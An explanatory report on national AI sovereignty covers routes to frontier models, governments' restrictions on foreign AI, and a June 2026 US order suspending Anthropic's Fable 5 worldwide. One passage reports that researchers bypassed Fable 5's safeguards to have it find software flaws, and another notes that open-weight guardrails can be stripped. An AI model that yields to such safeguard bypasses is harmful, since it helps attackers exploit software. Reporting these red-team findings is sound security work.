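# Whether countries should limit their access to frontier AI models for reasons of national sovereignty

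## What would it mean for a country to limit its access to frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The same model can answer questions, write software, read documents and images, and carry out long tasks as an agent, operating other programs on a user's behalf. Companies train these models by running an enormous computation over text, code and other data. This computation sets the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. Inference requires the weights and enough computing power, so anyone who lacks either has to use the model through someone who has both.

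In practice, only the United States and China have companies that make frontier models, so they are the producer states. Almost every other country is a dependent state. Its ministries, hospitals and firms get frontier models from a foreign company, and a foreign government can give that company orders. A dependent state can accept this arrangement, restrict it, or decline the models and use cheaper or domestic ones instead.

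### Who makes the leading models

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of companies with competitive models, many of which are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights so that others can run the model on their own machines.

How far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends on the measure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives a score of 65 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 to both OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth, according to the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. The firm revised its tests in late October, adding real software engineering and scientific research tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the old version.

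Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models, shows a much smaller gap. In the week to 22 November, a Google model led its general ranking with 1,527 points and the best Chinese model came 22nd with 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Arena's points follow the Elo system from chess, in which a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. People asking ordinary questions would hardly notice the difference. How much a country loses by using the second-best model therefore depends a good deal on what it uses the model for.

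### Four ways to obtain a model

A country can get a model through the supplier's online service, through a foreign cloud, by licensed hosting on domestic machines, or by downloading open weights. In the ordinary case control falls out like this:

| Route | Who can see the data | Who can change the model | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's online service | The supplier, and its government by legal order | The supplier | The supplier or its government |
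| Foreign cloud | The cloud company, unless encryption or a local operator prevents it | The supplier | The supplier, the cloud company or their government |
| Licensed hosting on domestic machines | The domestic operator | The supplier, through new versions | The domestic operator; the supplier only by ending the licence or support |
| Open weights on domestic machines | The domestic operator | The domestic operator | The domestic operator |

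Most people know frontier AI as an online service, such as ChatGPT or Claude in a browser. Other software can send queries through a programming interface. In both cases, every query travels to machines that the supplier controls. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what American companies sell to governments under the name of sovereignty. It reports that OpenAI offers partner countries versions of its models adapted to local languages and needs, but that customers can neither inspect the underlying model nor retrain it independently. OpenAI also lets customers in Europe and Asia store and process their data locally, but a foreign company can obey a rule to keep data in a country and still manage that data. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes data localisation, a rule about where data is kept, from data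 sovereignty, which is control over the data and over the technology that stores and processes it.

A government can use a model through a foreign cloud by renting computing power from a company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon Web Services (AWS). In the simplest arrangement, the American company owns and operates everything and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access, which makes the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. Microsoft is still subject to American jurisdiction, however. Both Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues interpret as an implicit admission that such an order could come.

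Other clouds put a local company in charge. In France, S3NS runs on Google's technology and is majority-owned by the French group Thales, while Bleu, a joint venture of French telecom and IT firms, runs on Microsoft's. The French operator holds the administrative access, an arrangement designed to block demands under the US CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad. AWS has built a separate European cloud with staff who live in the EU, but it owns all of it through German subsidiaries, and Meinhardt and colleagues judge that this gives narrower protection. All of these arrangements protect data better than they protect access, because the technology, and any closed model running on it, still comes from the United States.

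Licensed hosting means running a closed model on domestic machines. Its strictest form is the air-gapped system, which has no connection to the supplier's global network and sometimes none to the internet. Vetted local staff run it, mostly for defence, national security and critical infrastructure. Without a connection, the supplier cannot read queries or send a shutdown command. But it still owns the model, writes the licence and decides whether to provide newer versions, and Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of these systems are. Domestic data centres alone do not remove dependence on the supplier. OpenAI's programme for foreign governments includes domestic data centres for its models, but in 2026 the company itself decided to shelve the British one. Chinese firms make a similar offer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that Zhipu AI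 markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure", which combines Chinese models with hardware on the customer's premises. CSET judges that buyers remain dependent on Chinese technology even though they host the system locally.

With open weights, the country holds its own copy of the model. If the machines are domestic too, nobody abroad can see the queries, alter the model or recall it. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on a rented American cloud has taken back much of the exposure it meant to avoid. Users can retrain the model for their own language. They can also strip out its guardrails, the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. The country has no guarantee of a successor, and its copy will become outdated. Singh and Sengupta add that updates and connections to outside services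 can gradually bring foreign dependence back into a system that began as a domestic one. The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by some months, so this route usually delivers a model just short of the frontier.

### The layers underneath

The model is one layer of AI supply. It depends on data and on computing power, which comes from chips, data centres, networks and electricity. People use the model through applications, which are programs built on it. CSET also counts talent, capital, research and governance as part of this system. By CSET's figures, the United States controls 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%.

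A country can therefore be independent at one layer and exposed at the next. American companies design most advanced AI chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, Singh and Sengupta note, so a state that runs open weights at home usually still depends on foreign chip suppliers, even if it no longer depends on a foreign model supplier. US export controls on Nvidia's chips caused long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. However, Gul reports that the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. A foreign government can also act faster through some layers than others, since an online service can stop the same day, while chips already installed keep working after an embargo.

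### What sovereignty means here

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to decide for itself how people and institutions on its territory use AI, and to keep that ability under foreign pressure. It does not require owning every component. Politicians and salespeople use the term far more loosely, and much of the disagreement about whether to decline foreign models comes from people defining the term differently.

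Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) contrasts a "harder" notion of sovereignty with a "softer" one. The harder notion is self-sufficiency, with every layer domestic, which most countries cannot afford. The softer one is strategic autonomy, in which the government accepts foreign components but keeps some control and regulatory leverage over them. This is affordable, but it can create a false sense of security because the vendors keep leverage too. Stanford HAI settles on defining sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and rearrange them if necessary. Many governments can choose a supplier this year, but far fewer could replace it next year after a dispute.

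Singh and Sengupta put the same idea into a small economic model, with sovereignty as a continuum instead of something a country has or lacks. Their index is a weighted sum of four "pillars": data, computing power, control over models, and norms, meaning how well the systems reflect local languages and values. Separately, the government picks a degree of openness, O, between 0 (isolation) and 1 (full participation in foreign clouds, models and research). Openness brings benefits that level off and exposure costs that rise in a straight line. The best choice is the point where one more step of openness costs as much as it brings:

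O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight the government puts on its domestic sovereignty index, g is the size of the benefits from openness, and k measures how quickly those benefits level off. p is the harm from exposure, and λ is the government's sensitivity to that risk. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

The paper concludes that neither isolation nor full openness is often the best policy, but its formula does not show this. With illustrative values of α = 0.5, g = 1 and k = 4, the best level of openness is 0.25 when the cost of exposure, λp, is 1. It falls to 0 (complete isolation) when λp is 2 and rises to 1 (full openness) when λp is 0.4. The best policy therefore depends on the size of the benefits and risks. The paper does not measure these, but its model is useful for identifying what people would have to find out.

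Other researchers take a similar middle position but use different terms. CSET writes of "partial sovereignty". Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, prefers "AI agency", a country's ability to carry out choices that suit its interests. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives these countries four options, none of which is refusal: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other states, or hedge by using AI from several countries. This consensus warrants some caution because Singh and Sengupta work for the consulting firm Accenture, and Stanford HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, though it says that no funder sets its research agenda.

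A state can be sovereign in one respect but not in another. Tech Policy Press, drawing on the work of the political scientist Stephen Krasner, gives the example of the nineteenth-century Ottoman Empire, where the sultans legally owned all their land but foreign lenders controlled the customs income. Similarly, a ministry may have every legal right to regulate an AI model but no means of keeping it running.

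### Withholding, declining and steering

"Limiting access" can describe three different acts, and people who argue about sovereignty often slide from one to another.

A model's supplier or the supplier's government may withhold the model, and the dependent state has no say in the decision. When this ends access that users already had, it is a cut-off. For example, the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026.

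Declining is the dependent state's own act: the model is on offer and the state chooses not to use it.

Steering is a milder limit. The foreign model stays legal and available, but the government writes its purchasing rules to favour domestic suppliers. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026, is an example. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that its demand-side measures work through public procurement, and the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary lists sovereignty risk assessments by member states and a common procurement framework. The proposal sets four levels of assurance for public buyers. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes them, from lowest to highest, as infrastructure located in the EU, demonstrated independence from third countries,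 EU ownership and control, and full control of the supply chain. On that description, an American company with data centres in Europe could meet the lowest level.

The American suspension came nine days after the Commission published its package, and a legal commentary on Mondaq said the suspension gave the sovereignty agenda a prominence that no policy document could have. The suspension was an act of withholding. It is good evidence that dependence carries a risk, but it does not establish that declining or steering is the right remedy. A state that declines a model gives up its benefits for certain to avoid losing them unexpectedly.

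A government can also restrict only some kinds of access. On 26 October 2026, a ban on using the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude took effect for employees of Sweden's Government Offices, which serve the ministries, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026), drawing on Swedish public broadcasters, reports that the office's head of digitalisation cited risks to information security from AI developers that have no formal agreement with it. It adds that staff may still use Microsoft's Copilot, and that some can still reach ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform called Intric. The ban blocks one way of using the models but leaves the office about as dependent on American companies as before.

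A state could go further and refuse frontier AI for a whole sector, such as defence or health care, or for every public body. It could also try to forbid private firms and citizens to use a service that they can reach from any browser. An office can enforce a ban by changing the settings on its own computers, but a national ban would need network blocking and penalties, and it would affect businesses whose foreign competitors still use the model. Because of these differences, a sound argument for a ban in one office may not justify a national ban.

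### Three claims to test

Whether declining makes sense at any of these sizes depends on three claims.

How much a country loses by limiting its access depends partly on whether frontier models allow activities that earlier models did not. If they only do familiar work a little better, the country loses some convenience, but if they do things nothing else can, it loses the ability to do those things at all.

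Another claim is that cheaper models can replace frontier models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. In May the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January on its general index. For cyber capabilities, its *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. This claim and the claim about new activities can both be true, since a free model may be able to do by autumn what only frontier models could do in spring. The two claims conflict when a few months matter, as they do for someone trying to find the flaws in a power grid's software before an attacker with a better model does. According to Stanford FSI's memo, the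 distinction between tasks that need the frontier and tasks for which "good enough" AI will do is critical and often unresolved.

The remaining claim is that access isn't worth the dependence it creates. This is partly a value judgement, but it also depends on how likely a cut-off is, how much damage it would do, and what else a foreign supplier can do with its position. In Singh and Sengupta's formula, the disputes over new activities and cheap substitutes are about g, and the dispute over dependence is about p and λ. Someone who believes that cheap models do nearly all the work has a small g and should decline access even when the danger is slight, while someone who believes the opposite will want strong evidence of danger first. A country can also reduce the harm from exposure, and so lower p, without declining access, by keeping a fallback model ready to run, usually an open-weight or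 domestic one.

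## Which governments have restricted foreign AI models, and how far did they go?

Governments that import AI have mostly restricted foreign models only for their own employees, not for companies or citizens. They usually cite concerns about where data goes and seldom mention who could switch a model off. China, by contrast, restricts foreign models for its whole population, largely for political reasons.

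### Sweden

The Swedish block of 26 October 2026 is an office rule, not a law, and applies to work computers at the Government Offices. It came to light when Ekot, the news desk of Swedish public radio, saw internal staff information, according to Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026). If staff try to open ChatGPT or Claude, the system redirects them to Microsoft's Copilot, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The block doesn't affect the public or most other state employees. However, Dolejš reports in *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích* that the Tax Agency and the National Board of Institutional Care already have similar blocks, and that the debt enforcement authority is considering one.

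Euronews attributes the decision to security concerns over data processing. PCWPlus' *A svéd kormányzat blokkolta a ChatGPT-t és a Calude-ot biztonsági okokból* explains that without a suitable contract, whatever an employee types goes to outside servers, perhaps beyond the EU, and the supplier may use it to improve its models. Sweden had some evidence of this problem, as Dolejš reports that an internal check at the Transport Administration found staff had put sensitive information into ten AI tools. The Government Offices approved Copilot after a risk assessment and tightened its security settings, but have not published the details.

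The lack of a contract explains this block better than foreign ownership does, since Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American. OpenAI could presumably get its browser version approved by signing an agreement and passing the same assessment.

The office had also bought a more independent AI platform. On 8 July 2026, the Stockholm company Intric (2026) announced a contract to supply it to the Government Offices, where about 5,100 people can use it to build assistants that draw on the office's own documents. The company says the platform runs on Swedish infrastructure and doesn't depend on foreign clouds, and the contract includes installation on the customer's premises. Its chief executive, David Wallén, argued that the office's information cannot be held in systems where anyone but the Swedish state has technical or legal control. This is a sovereignty argument, but it comes from the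 seller. The purchase probably wasn't a reaction to the American suspension of Anthropic's Fable model, which came less than four weeks before the award, because public tenders usually take months.

Staff who still use ChatGPT and Claude through Intric are only partly independent of American suppliers. Unless Sweden has negotiated licensed hosting, their queries must still go to machines run by the American companies or their cloud partners. If the US government cut off both suppliers, the platform would keep running, but staff would need another model. This is still an improvement, because swapping the model inside a platform is much easier than replacing a product around which thousands of people have organised their work.

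Sweden's government does not want public bodies to avoid foreign technology in general. *A cloud policy for Sweden*, published by the Ministry of Finance on 28 May 2026, treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, with stricter standards where the risks are greatest. Public bodies may keep using market-leading products from outside the EU. Each makes its own assessment and is responsible for the result, which helps explain why agencies have imposed blocks one by one. The ministry recommends exit clauses in contracts and, for closed products, an advance plan for replacing them. It also warns that a European supplier can compromise Swedish sovereignty, for instance if authorities in the supplier's home country have a right to the data.

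### The European Parliament and the Cloud and AI Development Act

In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off the AI features built into its members' and staff's work devices, such as writing assistants and tools that summarise web pages. Politico, which saw an internal email, reported that the IT department could not guarantee the security of data sent to AI companies' servers and was still working out how much data the features shared. The department left programs such as email and calendars alone, and Politico mentioned no replacement for the disabled features.

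This was an administrative measure about confidentiality, like the Swedish one. An assistant built into the operating system may send text to a supplier when the user only wanted to tidy up a paragraph, whereas a civil servant who opens ChatGPT knows that the text is going to a supplier. The European Commission had met the same need by building its own tool, GPT@EC, which it introduced experimentally in 2024 to help staff draft and summarise documents, as Euronews (2025) reported.

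The Cloud and AI Development Act would reach much further, because it would shape public purchasing in every member state. Its four levels of assurance would affect American suppliers very differently:

1. The lowest level requires only infrastructure located in the EU, so a ministry that buys from an American company could be as exposed to an American order as it is today.
2. The second requires a supplier to demonstrate independence from third countries. The French-run clouds S3NS and Bleu look like candidates.
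3. The third requires EU ownership and control. AWS's European cloud would fail.
4. The highest requires full control of the supply chain. Hardly any AI service could meet this strictly while it runs on foreign chips.

The effect of these tests depends on whether officials apply them only to the company running the machines or also to the model. If they test only the company, an EU-owned firm running a Chinese open-weight model in Frankfurt could pass the third level. This might be reasonable, since nobody in China could switch that copy off, but it would surprise anyone who expected the law to favour European models.

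The Act is still a proposal. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both adopt it, and either can seek changes to the levels or to the purchases they cover. Governments also want different things from it. Before the Commission published its text, the Swedish Ministry of Finance described the aim as giving member states access to sovereign cloud services for activities that need especially high protection. Aldane, in *European Commission tables tech sovereignty package for AI, cloud and opensource*, describes the wider package as an effort to strengthen Europe's ability to produce chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. A government that wants protection will pay extra for a European service only where the data is sensitive, while one that wants to build an industry has reason to buy European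 much more widely, even when the foreign product is better.

### Bans on Chinese models

Bans on Chinese models are more common, and the governments behind them are more open about distrusting a foreign state. Most of the bans followed the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek published the model's weights, but most people used its app, which stored their data on servers in China.

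| Government | Date | Legal form | Who or what it covered | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Urgent order by the data protection authority | DeepSeek's handling of data on users in Italy | Inadequate answers about personal data |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Instruction from the digital ministry | Public agencies and critical infrastructure | Information security and data leaving Taiwan |
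| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Mandatory security direction | Federal government systems and devices | Unacceptable security risk |
| South Korea | February to April 2025 | Suspension at the privacy regulator's request | New downloads of the app | Compliance with privacy law |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Government decision after a warning from its cyber agency | State administration | Possible access to data by Chinese authorities |
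| United States | Made public 19 October 2026 | Order by the Department of Homeland Security | Most civilian federal agencies | Security, with no specific threat named |

These governments gave up very little by restricting DeepSeek. American models could do the same work, so no ministry had to go without AI or wait for a domestic model. Private citizens in all six places could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them at home.

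The American order has the widest definition of what counts as DeepSeek. It covers the company's own products and outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) points out that this could include an application that sends queries to DeepSeek while it runs, or any program whose author once got coding help from a DeepSeek model. Agencies may also be using DeepSeek without knowing it, because gateway services such as OpenRouter send each query to the provider they rank highest, and sometimes that provider is running a DeepSeek model.

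Worries about data reaching China would not justify so broad a ban, because when an American company runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, DeepSeek receives no data. The ban makes more sense if Washington distrusts the models themselves or wants to deny the company business and influence, but the department has not said which is the reason.

Orders of this kind are based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which set up a council of officials from several departments. The council can recommend removing a product from federal systems or excluding its supplier from federal purchasing, according to a notice on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. The regulations in the eCFR, the online code of federal rules, do not require bodies outside the federal government to remove anything unless an order extends to federal contractors and subcontractors. Udinmwen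 (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that private computers and personal use are not affected.

Diplomatic concerns also limited the American response. The underlying order dates from late July, and its publication in October drew an angry response from China, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. In 2025, an American committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts exports to listed companies. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reports that the administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A smaller country that trades heavily with China would have more reason to worry about retaliation.

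The Republican chairs of two US House committees want to go further. In a report of 20 November 2026, they recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them, according to The Record. The recommendations have no legal force, but if adopted they would affect private companies, some of which have already built products on Chinese models. The chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years, and the same could be true of a European ministry that builds its daily work around Claude. Unlike a dependent state, however, the United States can replace a Chinese model with a better one made at home.

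### China

China restricts foreign models through law and network filtering. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, govern services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion of state power. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. The national firewall already blocks ChatGPT's website.

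The Measures do not cover organisations that use generative AI internally without offering it to the Chinese public. A factory using a foreign model to check its own designs therefore falls outside them, though rules on sending data abroad may still apply.

In practice, the factory would struggle to get an American model because American suppliers also restrict access. OpenAI does not offer its services in China and began blocking API access from there in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its services, wherever they operate. Lifting the Chinese restrictions alone would therefore change fairly little.

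Chinese users have turned to domestic models. The content rules make political control an obvious motive, but the rules also helped Chinese developers by keeping their strongest foreign competitors out of the home market. It is hard to tell how much of the industry's success came from this protection, because China also had a very large market, many engineers and a technology industry that already ran its own search engines and social networks. A ban is unlikely to produce the same result in a country without these advantages.

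### Which of these are sovereignty measures?

The Swedish Ministry of Finance defines digital sovereignty as control over data and systems, so that no outsider can "influence, access or deny access to data or essential functionality". By this definition, a measure serves sovereignty if it takes one of those powers away from a foreign supplier or government, regardless of how politicians describe it.

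| Measure | Main motive | Does it reduce foreign access to data? | Does it reduce the harm from a cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish browser block | Confidentiality | Partly, since Copilot is also American | No |
| Swedish purchase of Intric | Confidentiality and control | Yes, for data that stays on the platform | Partly, if another model is ready |
| European Parliament block | Confidentiality | Yes, for the features it disabled | Hardly |
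| Cloud and AI Development Act | Industrial policy and control | Yes, at the higher levels | Yes, at the higher levels |
| DeepSeek bans | Security, with privacy in Italy and South Korea | Yes, for China | No, where users move to American services |
| House chairs' proposals | Security and industrial policy | Little, for models run on American machines | Yes, if American models replace Chinese ones |
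| China's restrictions | Political control, with industrial benefits | Yes | Yes |

The Swedish and parliamentary blocks are ordinary information security measures, which governments also apply to domestic products. Nover (2024) reported that the US House of Representatives barred its staff from two American products, the free version of ChatGPT in June 2023 and later Copilot, which its cybersecurity office considered a risk to users. Officials can also drop a model over a domestic dispute, as when the State Department, according to TechRadar, stopped using Claude on President Trump's orders. A government's decision to block a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it fears foreign control.

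The DeepSeek bans are harder to classify. They remove a foreign state's possible access to official data, so they pass part of the test. But a dependent state that bans Chinese services and keeps American ones moves more of its work to suppliers in one country. If sovereignty is the capacity to rearrange one's dependencies, as Stanford HAI defines it, the ban reduces the state's sovereignty. A narrower rule would forbid the Chinese app but allow the open weights on domestic machines. That would protect the data and keep a second source of models, but it would make sense only if the government were willing to trust the model itself.

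The higher levels of the Cloud and AI Development Act come closest to a democratic sovereignty policy, although they would apply only to public buyers and may change before they become law. China's restrictions meet the test for a sovereignty policy more fully than anything in Europe. That is a reason to use the word "sovereignty" carefully, because sovereignty in this sense belongs to the state, which can use it to control what its citizens read as well as to protect them.

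### Has any democracy declined frontier models altogether?

No democracy appears to have barred frontier models across its whole economy. Italy came closest at the end of March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI under privacy law to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, then restored it on 28 April after adding an age check and a way for users to object to the use of their data in training. The order applied only to OpenAI, and other AI services remained available.

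The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of Italy's ChatGPT block by comparing the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Their first study, published in 2023, found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. A later study, with more users, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

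Neither result is much help in predicting the effects of refusing foreign models today. The ban lasted four weeks, many people evaded it, and the model it removed could not carry out long tasks by itself. China has gone without American models for years, but it has strong developers of its own. Any estimate of what an ordinary country that depends on foreign models would lose by refusing them has to rest on what frontier models can do and how well the available substitutes do it.

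## Can a foreign government cut off access?

It can. In June 2026, a United States order to one company cut off users worldwide from two frontier models. The order lasted less than three weeks. People in the AI sovereignty debate have since disagreed about whether it was the first use of a power that dependent states must now plan for or a clumsy response to a security scare.

### The June 2026 order

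On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 refused fewer. It could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately and applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

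The letter contained no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. According to press reports summarised in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had warned senior officials that the bypass opened up the model's unrestricted hacking abilities. If that was right, anyone with a Fable 5 account, including foreign military hackers, might in effect have had Mythos 5.

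Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It argued that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them too. It added that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

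Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over the evidence. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the bypass, and the government did not publish its own analysis. Tech Policy Press pointed out at the time that almost everything on the public record was second-hand, much of it from interested parties. Awkwardly for the Commerce Department, Anthropic reports that the department's own AI testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

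The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored that model to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned worldwide on 1 July.

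According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Washington lifted the controls after Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses more harmless coding requests than before. Foreign users therefore regained access to a slightly more restrictive product, on terms Anthropic had worked out with the US government.

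For most of them the damage was probably modest. They could still use Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's older model, so they lost only the newer model's advantage over it for between 18 and 19 days. It was more worrying that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy, as Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Even Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, got no exemption.

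### How one letter could do this

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. Normally the department publishes a list of controlled items and destinations, and exporters check it to see whether they need a licence. The department can bypass this process with an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement applies from then on, without any public rule. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

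Under a long-standing rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The letter formally imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could not in practice apply for a licence for each foreign user.

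According to Mayer Brown, the department used the law in two new ways. It treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier controls concerned a model's weights or source code. It also treated remote use as an export. When someone in Madrid sends a question to Claude, the weights stay in the data centre and only an answer travels to Spain. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

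A narrower theory would make the order easier to defend. A model's answer can contain dangerous technical information, such as working code for an attack, and a foreign adversary who can get such answers has less need to steal the weights. Mayer Brown suggests that the department may have been targeting these outputs without claiming authority over AI models in general. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats it as unsettled whether a reply to a foreigner's prompt is an export.

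The geographical scope is harder to defend. One of the two provisions cited in the letter concerns the risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department used it to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein nevertheless judged the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), although he found the facts unclear.

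Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. A ruling against the government would help foreign users in a long cut-off, but they cannot count on a court to act in the first days.

How far such an order reaches depends on how a country obtains the model. Access through an online service or a foreign cloud can end the same day. A licensed copy on a disconnected machine would keep running, but the June letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A similar order could therefore stop the supplier from delivering new copies, and an operator who ignored it would risk American penalties. Open weights are the safest route because American export rules generally do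 not apply to technology and software that anyone can freely obtain.

### The 2025 plan for three tiers of countries

The Biden administration had proposed a more orderly way to ration AI. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025, sorted the world into three tiers:

1. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Sweden, could buy advanced AI chips with few limits.
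2. Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could buy them only up to a cap, which for a typical country came to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Companies could obtain more by meeting security conditions.
3. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal.

The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted open weights and ordinary remote use, so a company in Poland could have kept using ChatGPT or Claude.

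The rule would have placed a heavy, permanent burden on countries in the middle tier, but they would have known what to expect. The June order applied to every country equally and came without notice. Sweden was in the top tier in 2025, yet in June 2026 the department required the same licence for a Swedish user as for a Chinese one. An importing government can prepare for a chip quota by building data centres more slowly or bargaining for a better tier. It has no comparable way to prepare for a letter that only the Commerce Department and one company have seen.

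The government never enforced the three-tier plan. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry, partners and allies protested, and that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan. This is mildly reassuring, because it shows that publishing a plan gives allies time to object.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

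Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly did not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

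Next, on 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to hold back a model before launch. OpenAI complied the next day. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* announced a preview for a small group of partners whose names the company had shared with the government, and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

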